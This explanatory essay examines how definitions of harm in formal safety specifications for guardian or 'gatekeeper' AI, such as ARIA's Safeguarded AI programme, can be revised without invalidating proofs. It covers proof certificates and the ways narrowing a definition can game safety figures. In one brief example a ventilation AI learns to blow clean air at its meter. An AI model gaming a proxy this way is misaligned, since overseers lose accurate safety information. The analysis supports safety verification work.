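# Revising definitions of harm when AI safety proofs need them fixed

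## Harm categories, formal meaning and what a proof depends on

A guardian AI is a system that checks the actions of other AI systems and can block them. Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, but some researchers want a stronger assurance, a mathematical proof that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit. Such a proof requires an exact definition of harm. People disagree about what harm is, and definitions have shifted over the past few decades in fields including psychology and safety engineering. A definition can therefore become outdated while the proof that depends on it remains correct.

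Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general approach for this line of work in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testers can find failures but cannot rule out ones they missed, and that AI systems on which lives depend should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear power plants. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, calls its version of a guardian AI a "gatekeeper".

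### From an incident book to a formal definition

A harm vocabulary is the set of named categories, with their definitions, that a system or test uses to determine what counts as harm. For example, staff at a care home might record incidents in a book under the headings injury, distress and damage to property. Each heading has a definition, so injury might mean "any wound, bruise or fracture that needs treatment". The vocabulary is contestable if residents and their families have a procedure for challenging a definition and getting it changed.

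Staff at a care home can work with a loose definition of injury, because a nurse can ask the manager whether to record a bruise that nobody treated. A computer program can't settle the question that way. Suppose the home buys a robot trolley to carry lunches and installs a guardian program that checks each planned round before the trolley moves. The designers have to describe every possible round by a fixed list of variables: the trolley's speed, the position of each resident, whether the trolley touches anyone, and whether that person needs treatment afterwards. They then define Injured(v) as true of resident v exactly when the trolley touched v and v needed treatment.

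Injured(v) is a predicate, a formal term that is true or false of a thing in a modelled situation. The rule gives it a formal semantics by determining whether it is true or false in each situation the variables can describe. Under the rule, the untreated bruise is not an injury, regardless of what the nurse thinks.

The world model is a mathematical description of the states the world can be in and how actions change them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. They allow a set because designers sometimes cannot put a single probability on an event, such as how a resident will react to an approaching trolley. The safety specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in terms of the world model. For the trolley, it might require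 that the probability of a lunch round injuring someone be at most 0.001. A proof certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that a simple program can check. That program can be just a few hundred lines long, and people need to understand it but not the proof.

In symbols, the certificate for the trolley establishes

P(H) ≤ 0.001,

where H stands for "someone is harmed" and P is the probability that the world model assigns when the trolley follows its programmed policy. Every part of that line matters. If the designers left residents with walking frames out of the world model and later add them, P changes. If the home decides that one injury in 1,000 rounds is too many, the specification changes. If "harm" comes to include untreated bruises, the predicate H changes. Each change produces a different mathematical statement, and the old certificate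 does not automatically prove it. A proof holds relative to one fixed world model, one specification and one set of predicates.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a better definition of harm than a rule about contact and treatment, building on work by Beckers and others. It scores each outcome between 0 and 1 and sets a default score, the level that people would normally expect in the situation. An event causes harm when it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the trolley blocks a corridor and a resident misses her daughter's visit. That outcome scores 0.6, and another route would have led to one that scores 0.8. The trolley harmed her if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5, even though the events are the same. The definition is exact, but people who disagree about harm will now disagree about where to set the default.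 Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition only as a starting point, and concede that "harm" is a vague predicate with edge cases on which people disagree.

### Reasons to revise

Careful drafting can fix vagueness, but it does not resolve the kind of disagreement that Gallie (1956) described in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He argued that some concepts inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use, which no argument settles even though each side has respectable arguments and evidence. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. One person takes democracy to mean above all the power to remove a government, another equal access to office, and a third continuous participation in public life, yet all of them claim the same long tradition of revolt against inequality.

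Gallie set conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts, which different people can rank differently, and it must be open to changes that nobody can predict. People who use the concept must know that others contest their use. To separate such concepts from those that are merely confused, Gallie also required that all sides trace their use to a common exemplar and that their rivalry plausibly help develop what the exemplar began.

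Harm fits part of this list. It has components (pain, lost function, fear, humiliation) that people rank differently, and new circumstances keep producing cases that nobody foresaw. But harm is not an achievement, and it is hard to name an exemplar that everyone accepts, so applying Gallie's account to harm stretches it. The account itself is also disputed. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, blames the differing readings of the original thesis on its obscurity. Even without Gallie's account, a designer who writes down a definition of harm takes a side in an ongoing argument, however precise the wording.

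In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that even a word whose use nobody disputes can have "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a predicate has open texture if an object could turn up for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, chemists define gold by its spectrum, and then somebody finds a substance that passes every test for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation. "Mother" is a more familiar case, now that one woman can supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. Waismann wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

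Many philosophers object that nature fixes what counts as gold, so future science will settle the odd cases. That objection has little force for harm, which is hardly a natural kind. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues instead that Waismann did not properly separate questions about what a word means from questions about what speakers can know. The distinction may not matter much to someone who maintains a harm vocabulary, since in either case an event will occur that the definition does not settle. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can then rule the new case in or out, let the word carry two meanings, or coin new words such as "gestational mother".

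Formal semantics removes open texture inside the model, because the rule returns an answer for every combination of variables. Open texture returns when somebody has to translate an event into those variables. If the trolley's camera streams pictures of a resident's bedroom to a maintenance contractor, no combination of values for speed, position, contact and treatment describes what went wrong.

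The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car counts. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives two reasons why no drafter can settle all such cases in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully decided what they want. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has weighed quiet in the park against the children's pleasure. Hart makes the same point about the law of negligence, which requires reasonable care. He thinks that our aim of protecting people from harm stays indeterminate until experience supplies the cases. A lawmaker who fixes the meaning of a term gains predictability "at the cost of blindly prejudging" future cases.

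Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further and held that the wording of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself, according to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). On that view, the wording of a ban on vehicles in the park would not settle even whether it covers a car. Hart thought that few circumstances change how people judge the killing of a human being, so a flat prohibition with a short list of exceptions works well. If he is right, a fixed definition causes few problems for death and grave injury, but many more for distress or loss of dignity, where judgments of harm depend mostly on the circumstances.

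The psychologist Nick Haslam collected evidence that meanings have in fact shifted. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) examined six concepts from psychology: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He argued that each had expanded "horizontally" to cover new kinds of phenomena and "vertically" to cover milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes how this happened with bullying. In the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children, directed at someone weaker. It later expanded horizontally to cover adults in workplaces, shunning and online intimidation, and vertically to cover acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or higher power.

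Later work supports horizontal broadening more strongly than creep towards milder cases. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications (2024)* reviews studies of large historical text collections that found horizontal broadening within academic psychology for some concepts, including addiction, bullying and trauma. Researchers measured creep towards milder cases by the emotional intensity of the surrounding text, and the results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma were mixed. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* points out that meanings could in theory also contract. Designers therefore have good reason to expect meanings to change, but somewhat less reason to assume that they will always shift towards milder harms.

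Engineers have also broadened what they mean by safety. Habli (2025) writes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that system safety traditionally meant protection from physical damage, first to people's health and then to property, and more recently came to include psychological health and the environment. Some people who work on AI safety now want to add discrimination, misinformation, violations of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli leaves open whether those belong under "safety" or "responsible AI". He does argue that whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, and that the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should help answer it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria in a specification.

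Definitions may also need to differ between sectors. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general lists of AI harms are too broad to use in a particular sector until its own community has reworked them. They borrow the word "vernacularization" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities recast human rights principles in local terms. A leading general taxonomy defines misinformation harm as the spread of false or misleading information that causes people to form false beliefs. Kennedy and Vargas Campos, whose example is education, replace this with a category for learners who meet information that looks correct but is verifiably wrong, or that reflects reasoning others have rejected. The resulting harms, which are particular to schools, are weaker bonds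 between pupils and teachers, less trust in teaching, and a lost chance for pupils to transform themselves.

They describe the table that sets this out as "one plausible result". They assembled it from writing on education, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The example also shows the practical difficulty, since few designers would know how to represent trust between a pupil and a teacher in a world model. They admit that the work takes money and time, and that communities with bad memories of earlier research may refuse access. General taxonomies stay in use as starting points.

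### Reasons to hold definitions still

A guarantee is of little use if the party that gave it can redefine its terms. Suppose the care home tells families that a lunch round injures someone at most once in 1,000 times, and the trolley then breaks a resident's wrist. The management revises "injury" to mean harm that requires surgery, so the broken wrist, which needed only a cast, no longer counts. The published figure is still correct, and the trolley and the proof are unchanged, but the families have lost most of the information it gave them.

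Hart's chapter supplies much of the argument for revision, but he also recognised the need for stable terms. People must be able to apply many rules to themselves without asking an official each time, and they can only do so if the terms keep the same meaning. He thought every legal system compromises between that need and the need to leave hard questions open until they arise.

Differences in how harm is defined also make safety figures harder to compare. If one home reports injuries and another reports injuries and distress, a reader cannot tell from the two figures which trolley is safer. If the definition is revised between two measurements of the same trolley, a rise in the figure may reflect only the new definition. Local definitions add to the problem. Kennedy and Vargas Campos count it as an advantage of their method that it suits a sector in which AI safety policies can differ from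 one school to the next, but those differences would make it harder for a regulator to compare the schools.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular accounts of the growing attention to harm. One, which it associates with the political left, is that concern has progressively extended to people whose suffering others used to ignore. The other, which it associates with the right, is that over-sensitivity is producing fragile and aggrieved victims. Researchers on concept creep recognise that broader concepts may trivialise harm but may also help people recognise it and seek redress. A guardian AI whose definition simply followed current usage would favour one side of this dispute, and keeping the old definition would favour the other.

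Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees require a great deal of specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties of software, though they hope that AI will take over much of it. Until it does, every revision that forces a new proof adds to that labour, so designers have a motive to prefer revisions that don't require one.

Hart describes one arrangement that eases the conflict. A legislature sets a broad standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leaves an administrative body to specify what it means in a given industry, perhaps after an inquiry where interested parties argue for and against proposed rules. Penalties apply only after the body has decided. The definition then stays fixed until the body revises it, at a known time and by a known procedure. For a guardian AI, each revision raises the technical question of which old proofs still hold.

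### Which revisions a proof survives

In the trolley example, the world model contains 1,000 equally likely runs of the lunch round. In one run the trolley injures someone. In 20 other runs it injures nobody but distresses a resident. The designers have proved that P(injury) is at most 0.001. The home then considers three new definitions of harm.

| Definition of harm | Runs that count | Probability in the model | The bound of 0.001 |
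|---|---|---|---|
| Injury (the original) | 1 | 0.001 | Proved |
| Serious injury | 0 or 1 | At most 0.001 | Still holds, with no new proof |
| Injury or distress | 21 | 0.021 | Fails |
| Injury or loss of privacy | Unknown | None defined | Neither proved nor refuted |

Narrowing the definition to serious injury does not invalidate the proof. Every serious injury is an injury, so at most the one bad run counts. Widening the definition to "injury or distress" adds the 20 distressing runs and raises the probability to 21 in 1,000, 21 times the permitted level.

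Loss of privacy raises a different problem. The model has no variable for what the trolley's camera records or who sees the pictures, so the new predicate has no truth value in any run where nobody is injured. Treating the missing variable as "no loss of privacy" and reporting 0.001 again would be a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues guard against this by requiring a guaranteed safe system's world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. A new harm category can therefore make a previously adequate world model inadequate. If the designers add a privacy variable without changing what the model implies about injuries (a conservative extension, in logic), the old bound on injury holds, but the bound on the combined category still needs a proof.

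The general rule is short. Let O be the set of runs that count as harm under the old definition and N the set that counts under the new one. If the new definition implies the old, every run in N is also in O. Then O consists of N plus perhaps some further runs, whose probability cannot be negative, and so

P(N) ≤ P(O) ≤ 0.001.

A simple upper bound on the probability of harm carries over whenever every outcome that is harmful under the new definition was also harmful under the old one. If the world model supplies a set of probability distributions, the probability of harm under the new definition is no higher than under the old one for each distribution, so the worst-case probability is no higher either.

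When the implication fails, part of the old work is still usable. For any two definitions that the model can express,

P(N) ≤ P(O) + P(N but not O),

so the designers need a fresh bound only for the runs that the revision brings in. In the toy example those are the 20 distressing runs, with probability 0.020, and the sum is 0.021. If the designers had found no distressing runs at all, the wider definition would have met the original limit, and a proof about distress alone would have been enough to show it.

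The name of a category is a poor guide to whether the implication holds. Suppose the home defines "serious harm" as anything that keeps a resident in bed for a day. The category then includes a resident who stays in bed from fright after the trolley rushes past without touching her, even though "serious harm" sounds narrower than "injury". In the education example, the school's category includes a pupil who is shown a plausible wrong answer and spots the mistake, but the general category doesn't, because it requires a false belief. A parent misled by a chatbot counts only under the general category, since the school's concerns learners. Neither definition implies the other, so a proof about one would cover only the cases that fall under both.

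The rule also misses the care home's broken wrist. Redefining injury as harm that requires surgery narrows the definition, so the bound carries over and the certificate still checks. Narrowing requires no new proof, and it is also the revision that most tempts a party wanting to look safer than it is. Honest and convenient corrections are mathematically indistinguishable, so the check on narrowing has to come from the procedure for changing the definition.

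The rule applies only to upper bounds on the probability of harm. It doesn't cover, for example, the rate at which a guardian detects harmful actions. Suppose that of ten planned rounds that would have injured someone, the guardian blocks nine that would have caused bruises and lets through one that breaks a hip. Its detection rate for injury is 90 per cent, but narrowing the category to serious injury reduces the rate to zero.

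## ARIA's gatekeeper and the predicate "Harmed"

ARIA set out its design for a gatekeeper in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of the research programme of the same name. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, proposed that an AI system should run a power grid or a clinical trial only after a program had checked a proof about what the system would do there. He expected people to keep editing the safety specification. In his sample specification, narrowing the definition of harm can make a proved system fail.

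### From a proposed edit to a deployed system

The workflow begins with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Engineers train several copies of it further, each for a particular job. One copy takes part in a collective deliberation about risks and benefits and turns the results into patches to the specification. A patch is a proposed edit that people can inspect before accepting. Other copies talk to trusted experts or read scientific papers and data, and propose patches to the world model. Every patch goes into a version control system, which records each change and keeps past versions of the files, and people audit all of the patches.

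An AI system then searches for a proof that a trained controller meets the full specification, while the training process steers the controller towards behaviour that is easy to verify. A successful search yields a proof certificate. A checker, which engineers have formally verified, reads the certificate and returns true or false, and the controller goes into service only if the answer is true. The statement covers every starting condition C in an infinite family I:

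for every C in I, P(unsafe trajectory starting from C) ≤ p%,

where a trajectory is a complete history of what happens in the model.

Dalrymple's diagram limits the models that draft patches to roughly human-level ability, but allows strongly superhuman AI in the later stages. The checker will reject an invalid proof no matter how capable the AI that wrote it, but it can't detect a bad definition of harm, so only the human reviewers can keep one out of the certificate.

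The diagram ends at deployment. If a patch changed the definition of harm a year later, the controller in service would have a certificate for the earlier version. The checker can quickly test that certificate against the new specification, but a failure would show only that the old proof doesn't establish that the controller meets the new specification. The controller might still meet it. Somebody would have to repair the proof, find another, or take the controller out of service.

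Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Their reason is that a proof about a short period is easier to find, but the arrangement would also set a date for a revised definition of harm to take effect. They recommend monitoring too, for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Monitoring wouldn't reveal an outdated definition, because sensor readings don't show whether people have changed their minds about what counts as harm.

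### A language for making vocabularies

Patches have to be written in some language. ARIA could have supplied one with a ready-made ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that lists kinds of things and the possible relations between them. Dalrymple instead aimed for a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can build many such vocabularies. One of his examples is differential equations, which give everyone the same way to write down how fast a quantity changes, whether the quantity is a voltage or the number of people with influenza. He cited Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the outside world is endlessly complex, so researchers should build in methods for discovering its structure rather than their own picture of it.

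ARIA therefore prescribes no list of categories of harm. A team working on power grids could define harm by hours without heating, and a team working on medical devices could define it by the dose a patient receives. Either could add loss of privacy later without changing the language. The drawback is that "Harmed" may mean different things in different certificates. A flexible language also doesn't determine which old proofs remain valid after a definition changes.

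The revised edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* lists that kind of editing among the open problems for theorists and calls for a framework with version control for changes to "types and schemas". A schema defines what kinds of things a database can hold and what properties they have. Adding a property called "privacy lost" changes the schema, while correcting a patient's recorded dose changes only the data. Participants in a December 2023 workshop also asked for a way to represent potentially conflicting states of the same version-controlled data. This would let two rival definitions of harm both stay in the record until somebody chose between them.

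### The sample specification, term by term

Dalrymple illustrated the specification language with a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone. Lightly tidied, it reads:

E over ω∼Ω of [ ∃v: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one way all the unknowns could turn out, such as tomorrow's weather and which transformer fails. The world model draws ω from a source, Ω. It also has an empty slot, S, for whatever controls the system. With ω fixed and the AI controller in the slot, the model produces one history of events. If a controller that does nothing replaces the AI and ω stays the same, the model produces a second history with the same weather and the same transformer failure.

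Harmed(v) is true or false of person v in each history. ∃v means "there is at least one person v for whom", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The bracket is therefore true when at least one person is harmed under the AI but would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. E averages over all the draws, counting true as 1 and false as 0, which gives the probability that the bracket is true. The specification requires this probability to be below 1 in 10,000.

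Dalrymple didn't define "Harmed", but some consequences of the formula hold under any definition. It counts histories, not people, so a history in which the AI harms 500 people adds no more than one in which it harms a single person. Benefits don't offset harms, so if the AI saves 100 people and injures one who would otherwise have been safe, the history still counts against it. A controller that does nothing always passes, because its probability of causing harm is exactly zero. Dalrymple therefore needs separate requirements for how well the system does its job, which the workflow includes as specifications of task success.

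The choice of "do nothing" as the comparison also matters. Suppose a grid with nobody in control would black out within an hour and harm 1,000 people who rely on medical equipment at home. An AI controller keeps the grid running but carelessly cuts off 300 of them. The formula counts none of the 300, because all of them would have been harmed anyway. If the designers replaced DoNothing with the decisions of the grid's present operators, who would have kept those homes supplied, the formula would count all 300. Affected people might therefore want to challenge the comparison as well as the definition of harm.

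ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, Dalrymple's revised edition of August 2024, changes the predicate's name from "Harmed" to "Injured". Its summary of changes covers funding and the organisation of the research but not this renaming. In ordinary speech, injury is narrower than harm, which can include distress or the loss of a home. If somebody had already proved the specification for "Harmed", it would be unsafe to assume that the proof also covered "Injured".

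### How a narrower definition can break the proof

A simple upper bound on the probability of harm still holds if the definition of harm is narrowed. Dalrymple's specification is different because "Harmed" occurs in it twice, once without negation and once after a "not". Narrowing the definition makes the first occurrence true less often and the negated one true more often, so the probability in the specification can rise or fall.

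The following example is this report's own, not ARIA's. An AI controls the ventilation in a workshop with a pollutant in the air. A worker's exposure reaches 15 units if the AI does nothing and 25 if it acts. The definition counts a worker as harmed when exposure reaches a threshold.

| Threshold for harm | If the AI does nothing (15) | Under the AI (25) | Counted against the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
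| 10 | Harmed | Harmed | No |
| 20 | Not harmed | Harmed | Yes |
| 30 | Not harmed | Not harmed | No |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 narrows the definition, since everyone exposed to 20 units has also been exposed to 10. Suppose these exposures occur in one history out of 100 and nothing goes wrong in the others. With the threshold at 10, the probability in the specification is zero and the controller passes. At 20 it is 0.01, which is 100 times the limit. At 30 it returns to zero. If d is a worker's exposure when the AI does nothing and a is the exposure under the AI, the worker counts exactly when

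d < threshold ≤ a.

The AI adds the same 10 units whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 10, the definition already classes the worker as harmed, so the specification can't reflect that the AI has made things worse. The proof fails under the narrower definition, which reveals a fault that the wider one hid.

A company that wanted a better safety figure could exploit this. Under a plain bound, it would narrow the definition of harm. Here, it could lower the threshold from 20 to 10 and announce a stricter standard, and the figure would fall from 0.01 to zero.

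Part of an old proof remains useful after the definition narrows. Write H for harm under the old definition and N for harm under the narrower one, with a subscript A for the history under the AI and 0 for the history in which it does nothing. Consider a worker who newly counts, so that N_A is true and N_0 is false. If H_0 is also false, the old specification had already counted that worker, because N_A implies H_A. Otherwise the worker would have suffered a milder harm anyway, and the AI turned it into a more serious one. Hence

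P(N_A and not N_0) ≤ P(H_A and not H_0) + P(N_A and H_0 and not N_0),

where each term is the probability that at least one worker fits the description. The old proof bounds the middle term, so the designers need a new bound only for cases in which the AI aggravates a harm. In the workshop, the old term is zero and the new one is 0.01.

The designers could also delete the negated half and limit the probability that anyone comes to harm while the AI is in control. Narrowing "Harmed" would then be safe again. But the limit would also cover every harm that would have happened anyway, so no controller in a hospital could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

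### Harm measured against a default

A threshold on exposure is a crude definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a fuller one in an appendix, following *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). It relies on a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. To work out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst sets one variable by hand, leaves everything upstream of it alone, and recalculates everything downstream. In the appendix's simplified version, event A rather than event B causes outcome X rather than outcome Y if B would have brought about Y.

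As in the example of the missed visit, an event harms someone if the outcome scores below the default and some alternative event would have led to a higher score. Without the default, the definition would count too many events as harm. If a stranger decides not to give a passer-by £100, the passer-by is worse off than if the stranger had given the money, but few people would call that harm. The passer-by is no worse off than the default, so the stranger's decision is not harm under the definition.

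Suppose an AI that balances a power grid cuts off a tenant's electricity for two hours, and her evening scores 0.6. Another schedule would have given her 0.9. The verdict again depends on the default, since the AI has harmed her if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) offer a rival account in *Counterfactual Harm*. They measure harm by how far the outcome falls short of what would have happened under a default action. Suppose the tenant's evening would have scored 0.4 if the AI had done nothing, because the whole district would have lost power.

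| Account | What counts as the default | Comparison with 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues | A score of 0.5 | Above it | No harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | A score of 0.8 | Below it, and 0.9 was available | Harm |
| Richens and colleagues | Doing nothing, which scores 0.4 | Above it | No harm |
| Richens and colleagues | The other schedule, which scores 0.9 | Short by 0.3 | Harm of 0.3 |

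Dalrymple's sample specification is closer to Richens and colleagues' account than to Beckers and colleagues', because it compares the AI with a default action. However, it returns a yes or no for each person instead of an amount. Both accounts need a default that the causal model cannot supply. Beckers and colleagues need a judgement about what people can normally expect, and Richens and colleagues need one about what the system would normally do.

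The accounts also treat back-up causes differently. Suppose a robot breaks a worker's arm, and a falling shelf would have broken it a minute later. A simple comparison with inaction shows no difference, so the injury doesn't count. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's more elaborate theory of causation, which can still identify the robot as the cause. The appendix leaves that theory out for simplicity, and Dalrymple's formula has no equivalent.

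Tying the default to what is normal would also give less protection to people who are used to bad treatment. In a city where the power fails every evening, a two-hour cut is normal and the default is low, so an AI decision that causes such a cut might count as harming a tenant in London but not a tenant there. The default could even shift without anyone submitting a patch. If an AI controller cuts the power often enough, cuts become normal and later ones stop counting as harm. If the default were written down and could change only through a reviewed patch, any change would at least be visible.

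Lowering a fixed default can only remove cases of harm, because the condition about alternatives doesn't depend on it. If designers prove a plain upper bound with the default at 0.8, the same bound holds at every lower value. Designers who expect a dispute over the default could therefore use the highest one that anyone seriously proposes. This doesn't help when people disagree about the scores, which appear in both conditions, or when the predicate also appears after a "not", as in Dalrymple's formula.

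### Proving a bound for several definitions

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague predicate, and they rank ways of writing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no specification.
- At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions.
- At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a specification in ordinary language.
- At level 3, people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
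- At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide whether some human concepts apply to a physical state.
- At level 5, AI drafts the parts of the specification and people audit all of them.
- Level 6 covers comprehensive properties that take people substantial effort to write formally.
- Level 7 encodes everything people might want in every context.

The workshop's exposure threshold would be at level 3 and a general definition of harm at level 6. At level 4, engineers who retrain the network that recognises harm change the meaning of the predicate, even if nobody edits the formula. Unless the version control system treats the trained network as part of the definition, that change would go unreviewed.

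Designers often replace a difficult predicate with a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. A ventilation AI that must keep a meter's reading low might learn to blow clean air at the meter. A definition that was adequate for a weak controller may therefore need revision for a stronger one, even if nobody's idea of harm has changed.

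One of their replies to these difficulties is to use a conservative predicate, a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the workshop, the designers could require that the AI never raise anyone's exposure above what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A worker counts against the AI only when d is below the threshold and a is at or above it, which is impossible if a never exceeds d. One proof of the conservative condition would therefore cover every threshold, including ones nobody has suggested yet. But the condition would also forbid the AI from raising a worker's exposure from 1 unit to 2, even if all parties agree that harm begins somewhere above 10.

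They also suggest using several specifications at once, and their definition of a guaranteed safe system allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. If the designers prove the limit separately for each definition in a set, the operator can later switch between them without a new proof. Suppose the workshop uses a threshold of 10 but may move to 20, and the engineers have two possible controllers.

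| Controller | Probability at threshold 10 | Probability at threshold 20 | Output of the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 100 |
| Careful | 0.00006 | 0.00008 | 90 |

The limit is 0.0001. Both controllers meet it today, but only the careful one would also meet it after the switch. Requiring a controller to satisfy both definitions reduces the workshop's output by a tenth for as long as the threshold stays at 10, but leaves the workshop free to change the threshold. The more definitions the requirement covers, the more behaviour it excludes. A definition it doesn't cover, such as one that includes noise, would still need its own proof.

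A distribution over definitions gives weaker protection. Suppose designers give one definition a weight of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the probabilities of harm under them are 0.00001 and 0.0008. The weighted average is 0.000089, which is below the limit even though the probability under the second definition is eight times the limit. If a minority of the people affected hold the second definition, averaging overrides their view of what counts as harm.

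Dalrymple gave a general form for certificates that could make the requirement less costly:

for every θ in Θ, P(B given A) lies between l(θ) and u(θ).

Here A is a condition at an earlier time, B is a condition at a later time, and θ is an adjustable quantity that may take any value in the set Θ. The form allows the definition of harm to be put into θ, though Dalrymple did not suggest this. If θ is the threshold, one certificate could give an upper bound u for each value from 10 to 30. This would be a parametric proof, which covers a family of definitions. The certificate would remain valid even if the bound rose above 0.0001 for some thresholds. The workshop could run the fast controller today and know in advance which changes to the threshold would require a different controller.

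People would still have to choose among a set of definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For thresholds of 10 and 20, such a tool should find the worker whose exposure rises from 15 to 25, and the people deciding could look at that case before they voted. The paper also mentions a predicate that refers to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. That definition wouldn't need revising when opinions changed, but the world model would have to predict the group's judgements, and auditors would have to decide whether to believe the prediction.

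### Public deliberation on specifications

ARIA planned to leave such choices to deliberation among the people affected. Dalrymple's revised edition describes a substantial risk that people could learn to build AI systems that provably satisfy arbitrary specifications without everyone affected having an adequate say in them. In that edition, work on this problem moved into the part of the programme that builds shared tools, as TA1.4, "sociotechnical integration". The teams would develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and make "go/no-go" decisions on deployment.

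In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million. The money would fund between two and six teams of social scientists, lawyers and others for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA planned a further £1 million for later studies of the technology's effects on society.

One suggested topic was how to elicit "societal risk curves", which show how often people will tolerate accidents of each size, usually measured in deaths. A community might accept one accident every 1,000 years that kills at least ten people, but only one every million years that kills at least 1,000. Engineers already use these curves for nuclear power and aviation. Unlike Dalrymple's sample specification, the curves distinguish between one death and 500. But people must agree on what to count, which is much easier for deaths than for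 distress.

Another topic was how to bargain when people's goals and tolerance for risk are irreconcilable. The workshop example shows why negotiators would need to check a compromise against the model. Suppose the union wants the threshold at 10 and the employer wants it at 30. The probability of harm is zero under either definition, so the controller meets the specification. If the two sides settle on 20, the controller fails the specification. A compromise is a new definition, and proofs for the original two don't necessarily cover it.

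The call focuses on how people should set specifications and risk thresholds. It mentions accountability as a source of legitimacy, but its examples don't include a procedure for an injured worker to challenge a definition already in force. The public might therefore have a say in setting the definition but no way to challenge it later.

There is little evidence of results from the teams. ARIA replaced its thesis in May 2026, fourteen months after the planned start. The new version again described deliberation and bargaining as open challenges and reported no findings from the teams. None of the 17 works on its reading list is about either subject.

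### The 2026 thesis

Nora Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, wrote the new version. Her *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for changing course. First, frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled its plan to fine-tune models itself and moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Second, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce software and other systems with proofs attached, starting with cybersecurity.

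In Ammann's example, a specification still limits how likely the system is to cause harm, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Any proof of that limit would have the same problem if somebody narrowed the definition of harm.

Some of the planned tools deal directly with revision. Ordinary version control compares files line by line, and can combine two edits that make sense separately but not together. Suppose a specification sets a general exposure threshold of 10, a separate threshold of 10 for apprentices, and a rule that the threshold for apprentices must never exceed 15. One team raises the general threshold to 20. Another deletes the separate threshold, so the general one applies to apprentices too. Neither edit breaks the rule alone, but together they set the apprentices' threshold at 20, above the limit of 15. A line-by-line comparison might find no overlap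 and accept both edits.

Ammann wants the software to merge definitions as structured objects whose meaning it can examine, and to report which constraint a conflict violates. In this case, it would report that the threshold for apprentices had exceeded 15. This protects only constraints that somebody has written down formally. If the rule about apprentices existed only in a staff handbook, the software would accept the merge.

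She also wants the system to check proofs incrementally whenever somebody writes to the database, so that it needn't recheck everything when new facts are added. This would work for adding a category that leaves the old ones unchanged. Editing "Harmed" itself is harder, because it changes the meaning of every stored theorem that mentions the predicate. The system would need to record which theorems depend on which definitions and recheck all those that depend on the edited one. Ammann promises incremental checking for additions but doesn't explain how the system would handle a revised definition.

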